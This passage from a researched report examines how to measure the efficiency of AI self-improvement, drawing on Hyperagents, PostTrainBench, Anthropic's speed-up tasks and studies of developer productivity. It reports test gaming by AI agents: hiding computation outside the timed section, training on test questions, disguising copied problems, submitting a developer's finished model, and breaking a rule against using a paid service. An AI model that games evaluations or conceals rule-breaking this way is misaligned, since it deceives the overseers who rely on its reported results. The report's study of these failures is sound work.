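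The size of the gain also depended heavily on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested the agents from the Polyglot runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. HGM's agent, which had gained 27 points on Polyglot, scored 3.4 points below the initial agent. MGM's agent, which had gained 42 points on Polyglot, scored 10 points above the initial agent.

### Scoring edits before they run

HGM has no evidence about a new agent until it is tested. Before then, if τ is 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever the new code contains. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, try to predict an edit's value from its text. They convert the edit into eight numbers and combine these with the parent's score in a linear formula. At each step the agents propose eight edits, and only the one with the highest predicted value is tested.

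The formula needs training data, so each run first tests 96 edits. Darzi and colleagues count these tests toward the run's budget. A Polyglot run has 9,280 tests, and labelling the training edits uses 6,144 of them. The rest are enough for only 24 search steps, while HGM's rule for choosing parents gets 144 steps from the same total.

The table shows average scores over twelve runs on tasks not used in the search. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems.

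| Benchmark and model | Initial agent | HGM's rule | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The text of an edit seems to carry some information. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the full formula did 2.83 points better than a version that used only the parent's score (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 5.01). The predictions still correlated only weakly with the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34.

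The prediction method's advantage over HGM's rule is less certain, at 1.92 points in the same setting with an interval from −0.87 to 4.70. The comparison also leaves out HGM's way of allocating tests one at a time, because every method tests each new agent on a fixed set of tasks. The shared budget counts tests but not the writing of edits. The prediction method writes at least 288 edits per run, compared with 144 or 176 for HGM's rule, so its small lead could disappear if the budget also counted writing edits.

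## How the Hyperagents study tests the improving agent on its own

An agent's clade metaproductivity depends partly on performance that its descendants inherit, so it does not isolate the agent's skill at making improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test that skill directly by giving an improving agent a fixed starting program and a fixed number of attempts, then measuring how much better the best result is than the starting program. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the figures below come from its November revision. Its first author, Jenny Zhang, also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which the new system extends beyond coding.

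### Two agents in one program

A hyperagent is a Python program with two parts. The *task agent* solves tasks, and the *meta agent* rewrites the program to improve it. The meta agent can edit both parts, so it can change how it makes future edits.

Zhang and colleagues start with a very simple task agent and a very simple meta agent. The task agent sends the task to a language model in a single call and returns the answer. The meta agent has a command line and a file editor, and is given earlier test results and the number of rounds left. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

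In the DGM, a single coding agent both solves tasks and rewrites its own code, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at modifying itself. That assumption is much weaker outside coding. In the paper's example, learning to write better poems does not make an agent better at rewriting programs.

The DGM also relies on a human-written step that the agents cannot edit. This step analyses a failed coding task and turns the failure into an instruction for the next change. When Zhang and colleagues used the DGM unchanged to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, its median test accuracy was 0.0. After they rewrote the step for the new tasks, accuracy reached 0.590. The researchers who rewrote it were therefore part of the producer.

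### An editable meta agent against a fixed one

The first experiments kept the DGM's archive and ran for 100 iterations of modification and testing on two kinds of task at once. One was the paper review just described. In the other, agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

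For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the same system with the initial meta agent making every edit. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% intervals.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed initial meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
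| Editable meta agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The editable version did significantly better than the fixed one on both tasks. Its lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but the editable version did not need to be adapted by hand.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSIFlow*, found a similar effect in a different system. Their meta agent decides whether to retrain the task agent's model, rewrite the program around it or revise its outputs. It also stores lessons from each round. When the researchers turned off this learning, the average score across three domains fell from 51.2 to 45.5.

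Comparisons like these cover a whole run, in which many meta agents work on many task agents. They are good evidence that letting the meta agent change helps, but they do not show how skilled any single meta agent has become, or whether it learned something general or only something about reviewing papers.

### Improvement@k

To measure one meta agent's skill, the Hyperagents study introduces *improvement@k*, the gain in test performance from a starting task agent to the best of up to k agents that the meta agent generates from it:

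imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max Evaluate(A′, T) − Evaluate(A, T), over the generated agents A′

The meta agent M is the producer, the starting task agent A is the starting system, the number of attempts k is the budget, and the set of tasks T is part of the evaluator. G is the procedure for choosing parents and generating agents. M can modify A or any of its descendants, so useful edits can accumulate over the k attempts.

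In practice, the experimenter selects the best agent on validation tasks and then reports its gain on separate test tasks. Suppose the starting agent scores 20% on the test tasks, and M generates three agents:

| Generated agent | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 40% |
| Second | 50% | 47% |
| Third | 45% | 52% |

The second agent scores highest on validation, so improvement@3 is 27 points, even though the third did better on the test. Picking the highest test score instead would tend to overstate the improvement because of luck, and this bias grows with k. If 50 agents each had a true accuracy of 60% and took independent tests of 100 tasks, the highest score would average about 71%.

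The meta agent has to stay fixed during the measurement. Otherwise, a poor meta agent that turned itself into a good one after 20 of its 50 attempts might finish with gains similar to those of one that was good from the start, and the result would not show that the second started out much better. Zhang and colleagues therefore reset the meta agent to M at every iteration, so the same code writes every modification. The meta agent can still read the results of earlier attempts.

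Freezing the meta agent also limits improvement@k to gains in task agents, so the metric leaves out a meta agent's ability to produce better meta agents.

### Choosing agents by their descendants' gains

To find out whether improvement skill is general, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a task that had played no part in their evolution, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. The best paper reviewer in a run is not necessarily the best improver, so they chose by a growth score instead:

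G(i) = average over all descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d(i, j)

In this formula, αᵢ is the agent's own score on the original tasks, αⱼ is a descendant's score, and d(i, j) is the number of generations between them. A child's gain counts at 60% of its value, a grandchild's at 36% and a great-grandchild's at 21.6%. Later gains are discounted more because the original agent contributed less to them. Only agents with at least three descendants are eligible.

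Agents A and B from the earlier discussion of clade metaproductivity scored 50 and 30. Suppose each now has a line of three descendants, scoring 50, 51 and 52 for A and 40, 45 and 48 for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Child's discounted gain | 0 × 0.6 = 0 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| Grandchild's discounted gain | 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 | 15 × 0.36 = 5.4 |
| Great-grandchild's discounted gain | 2 × 0.216 = 0.43 | 18 × 0.216 = 3.89 |
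| Growth score (average) | 0.26 | 5.10 |

B has by far the higher growth score, even though A's clade has the higher pooled score.

The growth score still favours agents that start with low scores, since they have more room to improve. It also gives an ancestor partial credit for edits that its descendants wrote. These flaws matter less here than in a final measurement, because the score only picks the candidates, which improvement@k then tests on new tasks. But the results describe the most promising agent from each run, which may be much better than a typical one.

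### The transfer experiment

For each grading task, the agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines. It must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its accuracy is the share of its grades that match those of human experts. The study used 100 tasks each for training, validation and testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the modifications, and a smaller model, o4-mini, graded the solutions. Each meta agent had 50 iterations, so the result is improvement@50. The study ran every condition five times.

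| Meta agent | Procedure | Median gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
| Initial | Hyperagents | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| From hand-adapted DGM runs | DGM | close to 0 |
| From Hyperagents runs | Hyperagents | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The transferred hyperagents also scored 0.0 on grading before their first edit, so the whole gain came from work done on the new task. The hand-adapted DGM had done nearly as well as Hyperagents at robot reward design, but its agents were almost useless for improving a grader, a difference that the two systems' task scores did little to predict.

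Five runs is a small sample, and the intervals just span the worst run to the best. But every run with a transferred hyperagent beat every run with the initial one by a wide margin, which would be very unlikely by chance.

A transferred hyperagent includes both a task agent and a meta agent, and either could be responsible for its success. A task agent that had become easier to adapt might let even a poor meta agent succeed. To check this, Zhang and colleagues treated each transferred hyperagent as a series of code changes and removed all the changes to one part. This gave four combinations, each with a frozen meta agent.

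| Part transferred | Gain in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The comparison between "neither" and "meta agent only" is the strongest evidence in the study, because the two conditions differ only in the meta agent's code. They have the same starting task agent, language models, evaluator and number of attempts. The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all the benefit, and transferring the task agent as well makes no clear difference. However, the one gain of 0.56 with only the task agent transferred shows that the starting system can occasionally matter a great deal.

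Unlike Sunehag's test for recursive gain, this comparison gives the evolved meta agent and its ancestor the same task agent to improve, so neither has an easier starting point. The evolved meta agent achieves a larger gain from the same number of attempts. But this is a single comparison between the first and last meta agents in a lineage, so it does not show that each generation was better at improving agents than the one before.

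### What the meta agents learned

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general-purpose tools that the meta agents had built for themselves. These included a tracker that records scores across generations and calculates whether they are rising, and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one memory entry about paper review, the agent noted that generation 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many good papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and it planned to combine the two.

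Some meta agents also learned to detect a common failure in which nearly every answer is the same. In one case, a reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the meta agent corrected this bias, the reviewer's accuracy rose to 63%.

These tools could plausibly help on any task with repeated tests. But the ablation transfers the whole meta agent, so it does not show which tools produced the gain, or whether simpler learned instructions would have been enough.

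Being able to edit the meta agent also does not guarantee useful edits to it. In *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), a comparison of self-improving agents, Hyperagents kept 80 modifications on a task called Combat. None of these changed the meta agent, although Hyperagents was allowed to modify the entire codebase. A rising task score in such a run would not be evidence that the meta agent had improved.

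### Why a starting score of zero is a problem

The initial task agent scored 0.0 on grading because it failed to give its answers in the required format and the evaluator counted them as wrong, not because its language model was unable to grade. The same thing had happened in paper review, where Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement was learning the format.

Some of the 0.63 gain must therefore reflect grading ability that o4-mini already had. For example, if o4-mini would have graded half the solutions correctly with proper formatting, 0.50 of the gain came from fixing the output and only 0.13 from better grading. The real split could be quite different.

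The formatting problem also makes the transfer less demanding than it appears. The evolved meta agents came from runs that had already overcome the same problem in paper review, so they may already have been adapted to fix it first. Diagnosing a broken output is an improvement skill, and the initial meta agent mostly failed at it in 50 attempts, but it is a narrower skill than improving a grader that already works.

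Another experiment started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people designed for this benchmark, which scored 0.670 on the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues combined it with a transferred meta agent, let both parts change for 200 iterations, and obtained a grader that scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. So the system can improve on good human work, but by 3 or 4 points instead of 63. The experiment compares two graders rather than two meta agents, so it gives little evidence of how much the evolved meta agent contributed.

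Improvement@k treats a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 as equal to one from 0.7 to 0.8, which is usually much harder, so the smaller gain does not mean that the meta agent had become worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that the metric does not bias their main comparison, because all the agents in it start from the same level. However, readers cannot compare improvement@50 scores across tasks or starting points.

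The evaluator raises a separate concern. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security study of self-modifying agents, reports an accidental answer-key leak in the released Hyperagents code and patches it before running its own experiments. This does not show that the leak affected any published score.

### Whether the gains compound

If improvement skill compounds, an evolved hyperagent's advantage should grow as it continues to rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by unfreezing the meta agent and running the system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. The median test score was 0.640 (0.550–0.720) for runs that started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that started from the initial hyperagent. The difference was not statistically significant.

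The initial hyperagent achieved nothing in a typical run when its meta agent was frozen, but it almost caught up with the transferred hyperagents when it could rewrite itself and had four times as many iterations. The transferred hyperagents progressed faster early on, so what they had learned gave them at least a head start. For improvements to compound, they would also have to produce better improvers than the initial hyperagent did.

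The two groups may differ in improvement skill even though the test didn't show it. Both finished close to ProofAutoGrader's 0.670, and if scores much above that are hard to reach with o4-mini, even a large difference in improvement skill would produce only a small difference in accuracy. A clearer test would freeze the meta agents at the end of these runs and measure each one's improvement@k on another new task.

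Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. They report that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. The language model was frozen, so all the gains came from the code and prompts around it.

The rule for choosing parents was also fixed, except in a preliminary experiment where the researchers let hyperagents rewrite it, starting from random choice. The average test score over paper review and robot reward design was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

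### Attempts are not costs

Improvement@50 gives every meta agent the same number of attempts, but not the same resources. An evolved meta agent can call the language model more often in each iteration, up to a time limit, so it could produce a larger gain per attempt but a smaller gain per token. For this reason, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting improvement against evaluation calls, tokens and elapsed computation.

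Two systems can use very different numbers of tokens for the same number of iterations. *MetaShare* (2026), a later system, uses three meta agents where Hyperagents uses one, which roughly triples the tokens used for self-modification in each iteration. By the estimates in the Hyperagents paper, 100 iterations on mathematics grading take about 33 million tokens for self-modification and 11 million for evaluation. Tripling the self-modification tokens raises the total for those 100 iterations from about 44 million to 110 million.

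The same estimates can be used to calculate roughly whether transfer saved tokens. The 100-iteration run on paper review and robots took about 83.6 million tokens, which improvement@50 leaves out because the run took place before the measurement began.

| Route to a mathematics grader | Estimated tokens | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier run, then 50 iterations with the transferred agent frozen | 83.6 + 22 = 105.6 million | 0.63 |
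| 200 iterations from the initial hyperagent, unfrozen | 88 million | 0.61 |

For a single new task, the transfer route uses more tokens in total and gives about the same accuracy. If the evolved hyperagent could be reused on a second task with similar token use and results, the totals would be about 128 million tokens with transfer and 176 million without. The saving may be smaller, since the initial hyperagent could have come close to its final score well before iteration 200. The calculation also assumes that evolved and initial meta agents use the same number of tokens per edit, whereas a measure of improvement efficiency would need to record the number each one uses.

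## Research tasks with a fixed starting point

In the Hyperagents study, every meta agent had to improve the same task agent. Other researchers apply this design to ordinary AI research by giving each AI system the same training program or small model, limiting its time or computation, and measuring how much the system improves it. The system works on something other than itself, so its own benchmark score does not set the starting point, and strong and weak systems have the same room for improvement.

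The design covers only one round of improvement. Nobody uses the faster program to build a better version of the model that wrote it, so the result cannot show recursive gain.

### How the time budget changes the ranking

METR released RE-Bench, an early benchmark of this kind, in November 2024. It has seven automatically scored research-engineering problems in machine learning, and METR designed it to compare AI agents with human experts under time limits, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

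Whether the AI systems or the experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports in its AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2025) that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours.

When the time budget rose from two hours to 32, the experts' score therefore grew by a factor eight times as large as the AI systems' score did. Suppose that after two hours the experts scored 1 and the AI systems scored 4. If the AI systems reached 6 after 32 hours, the experts would have reached 12. The extra 30 hours would have added 2 points to the AI systems' score and 11 to the experts' score.

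A single score would have hidden the point where the experts' line and the AI systems' line cross. A curve of the level reached at each budget also shows how much another hour would improve the result, which helps in deciding whether to let a producer continue. Sunehag's grasp is a curve of this kind, with outside information held fixed. The two lines could cross at a different point if the budget were measured in dollars instead of hours.

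The AI systems in this comparison are long out of date, but the problems remained in use. METR's original time-horizon paper includes them among the tasks on which it timed skilled people.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists speed-ups of 16.5× for Opus 4.5 and 34× for Opus 4.6.

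The models' gains are comparable because the starting code, the checks and the goal were fixed. However, *When AI builds itself* does not report how many hours, tokens or attempts each model used. Mythos Preview may have found a far larger speed-up with the same computation, or it may have worked for much longer. Only the first would be clear evidence of higher improvement efficiency.

The size of a speed-up is also a poor measure of the work it takes. Another task in Anthropic's suite is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a specialised chip. Anthropic equates a 4× speed-up on this task with one hour of human work, 200× with eight hours and 300× with forty. Going from 4× to 200× therefore takes seven more hours, and reaching 300× takes another 32. The speed-up also depends on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental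 one.

A 52× speed-up of one program does not make AI research 52× faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have probably already found many of the easy speed-ups in the code behind a commercial model.

Even if the speed-up did carry over, it would shorten only the training part of research. Suppose an experiment takes ten hours, with four for training and six for planning, evaluation and interpretation. Making the training 52 times faster cuts it to about five minutes, but the experiment still takes just over six hours, so the overall speed-up is about 1.6×. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

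Mythos Preview also cheated by moving the relevant computation into a function outside the timed section, so that the timed code only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the runs that its checks flagged and had people review the best-scoring ones.

Anthropic uses these tasks to rule out dangerous research ability. A model that fails them probably lacks skills it would need to accelerate AI research, but a pass is much less informative. Mythos Preview beat the human thresholds on nearly all of them, yet Anthropic judged from daily use that it was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. Staff listed weaknesses such as research taste, checking its own work and managing ambiguous week-long tasks.

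### Post-training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a larger task: post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions. An AI agent receives a base model, a target benchmark and a limit of ten hours on one H100, a processor for AI data centres. The agent has internet access but no starter code or training data, so it must find or create the data, write the training program and decide what to try.

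The study pairs each of four small base models with each of seven benchmarks, which makes 28 tasks. The agent is not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the evaluator or submit a different model.

The base models average 7.5%, and the versions their developers post-trained average 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, reached 23.2%. The overall score is an average that weights each of the seven benchmarks in inverse proportion to the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. An agent's total gain divided by the total gap therefore equals the average share of the gap it closed on each benchmark. For Opus 4.6, that is (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%.

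The average combines very different results. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, but only 12% on AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it closed 61%, but this only raised the base models' score from 8.5% to 25.5%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

As in the Hyperagents study, part of the gain comes from teaching a model to answer in the required format. Rank and colleagues expect that better formatting and instruction-following alone could bring scores to around 30%. The base models reached 18.1% without any training when given worked examples in the prompt. On BFCL, however, examples raised the score only from 1.5% to 1.7%, while Opus 4.6's training raised it to 75.9%.

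Some agents did better than the developers on single benchmarks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, the agent was optimising for only one test, while Google was building a general-purpose assistant.

### Equal hours, unequal costs

PostTrainBench fixes the processor and the maximum number of hours, but agents can spend very different amounts on language-model calls. The table compares each agent's gain over the base models with the estimated cost of those calls.

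| Agent | Score | Gain | Cost of model calls | Gain per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 15.7 points | $600–750 | 2.1–2.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 14.1 points | $225–310 | 4.5–6.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 13.9 points | under $35 | over 39 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 9.6 points | about $420 | 2.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 points | about $85 | 2.8 points |

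Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but GPT-5.2 gained at least 15 times as many points per dollar spent on model calls. Including the cost of the processor, which is up to about $840 for all 28 tasks, narrows this gap. If both agents had used their full ten hours, GPT-5.2 would have gained about 1.6 points per $100 of total spending and Opus 4.6 about 1 point. The difference between their scores is also small compared with the variation between runs.

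Token use matters in a similar way. When Rank and colleagues raised GPT-5.3 Codex from medium to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%, but it used 2.8 times as many tokens, so its gain per million tokens fell from about 0.6 points to 0.35. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high effort used about twice as many tokens as medium effort and gave a lower score.

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents reached 10–12%, a gain of 2.5 to 4.5 points. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours and finished at 19.7%, an average gain of about one point per hour over the last nine hours. Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours. If the gains in the first hour come mostly from fixing the format, a one-hour test would provide little evidence about harder improvements.

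These curves show the time agents were allowed, which is often more than they used. Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped within two or three hours, and the researchers abandoned 20-hour runs because agents often finished in under ten. A curve can therefore flatten because the agent can't find further improvements or because it stops too early. Each time GPT-5.5 stopped early, the PostTrainBench team prompted it to continue, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. The person who typed those prompts therefore contributed slightly to its results.

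The scaffold matters much more. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, which is almost no gain. Several later systems raise scores by improving the workflow. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one that organises data-preparation attempts in a tree and another that separates planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into explicit steps.

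Newer models also do better. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.8% with Qwen3-4B, one of the base models. The base model itself scored 4.5%, and its developer's version scored 44.8%. These results are not comparable with the earlier averages over four base models, because Qwen3-4B is unusually strong to begin with. In the original study, worked examples in the prompt were enough to raise its score to 31.7%.

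### Cheating and the evaluator

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. Rank and colleagues had another language model inspect each run's code, and gave flagged runs the score of the untrained base model. In an audit of newly added agents, that model flagged 23 cases across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and most of those 12 involved HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

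Several agents trained directly on test questions. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the entire GPQA test ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model.

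In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. Around the seventh hour, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the model's context window.

Because a flagged run counts as no improvement, the score reflects both skill at post-training and compliance with the rules. The inspecting model can also flag legitimate runs or miss cheating, so some of the remaining gains may come from cheating. This makes improvement efficiency harder to measure, since copying the test takes far less effort than any other way to raise the score.

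### An open problem with a numerical score

Agents have more freedom when the researcher fixes only the problem and the score. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computation.

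The agents achieved far more, but they also worked longer. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the pair gained about 0.29 percentage points per hour, compared with 0.12 for the agents. The researchers weren't necessarily more efficient, because the first 23% may have been the easiest part and an agent-hour may cost much less than a researcher-hour. It would be fairer to compare the pair's result with how much the agents had recovered after 80 hours.

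Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Research questions without a score to raise

Much research has no numerical score to improve, and this seems to make it harder for AI. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

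Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of research with what they call *shadow evaluations*. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper, which one or more of the original authors graded as they would a conference submission. The original papers were not online, so the agent could not look up the answers.

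Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls and a separate allowance for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The people running the study fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agent tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for negative findings. In the second paper, it concluded from a few failed detection methods that no such method could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

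The agent also used its budget badly. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-call credit unspent, although the agent's own reviews had never recommended accepting either paper. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its native scaffold. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left little for scaling up its best candidate. The resulting paper had many of the same flaws.

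Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, which the company had deliberately limited in its ability to do frontier AI research.

How much the failures matter depends on how much AI progress requires this kind of research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also argues that Claude is already good at such work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions. But even incremental work requires someone to notice that an approach has failed, which the agents did poorly.

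The shadow evaluations test the level of research an agent can reach but don't measure a rate of improvement, because the agent starts from a question and there is no earlier version of the paper to compare against. Each main experiment also used only one budget, so the rejections do not show how large a budget an acceptable paper would have required, or whether these agents could have produced one with any budget. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since neither Opus run used up the resources it had.

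To estimate a rate, an experimenter could have the same agent attempt a question at several budgets and ask the original authors to grade every paper without knowing its budget. If the agent's papers began to pass, the experimenter could take the lowest budget at which they passed reliably as the amount needed to reach that standard. Each grade takes an expert days of work, so even a rough curve would require a lot of expert time.

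## Developer studies and company figures on automated work

Benchmarks with a fixed starting point mostly test what an AI system can do by itself. Inside AI companies, people and AI systems usually work together, so the evidence from there is about how their joint work has changed. Using AI may save people time, which may let them complete more work. Some of that work may yield usable results, and some of those results may make the next AI system more capable. Improvement efficiency is that final gain in capability relative to the resources spent on all of these steps. Most studies measure an earlier step, and the most careful ones cover ordinary software development rather than AI research.

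### Time saved on each task

METR's randomised trial of July 2025 measured time saved. According to Fortune, the participants were 16 experienced software developers who worked on open-source projects and chose their own tasks. They described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use, so they could not save the easiest tasks for AI.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

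The slowdown result is now out of date because the AI tools were from early 2025. The gap between the believed and measured effects still matters because companies often estimate uplift by asking their staff. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concludes that the company's survey on model use provides little evidence about the level of risk. The reasons include the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions and the survey's sample size and framing.

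METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer).

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse.

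A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total time by 45%, from 80 hours to 44. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial finds no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

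Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Even an exact figure for time saved would cover only the first step from faster work to AI improvements. A developer who needs 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours, provided the tasks and their quality stay the same. Some participants told METR that both had changed.

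### From pull requests to releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the amount of work completed by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

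The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to coworkers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

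The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only 1.7. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

Output per developer rose and output per dollar of AI fell, so the overall change in efficiency depends on what a developer costs. If a developer costs $15,000 a month (an invented figure), the total cost per pull request fell by about 38%, because AI was still a small part of the total. The saving would disappear if AI spending reached about $10,600 per developer per month with no further rise in output. An AI company that runs many more agents could be much closer to that point.

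Pull requests are also only proposals. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the averages above, these shares imply that people examined about eight pull requests per developer per month closely enough to comment on them in early 2025, and about nine in April 2026, although the typical pull request had become longer. AI reviewers covered much of the volume that had no human comments.

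The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the additional code worked. However, He and colleagues note that none of their checks measures how much that code accomplishes.

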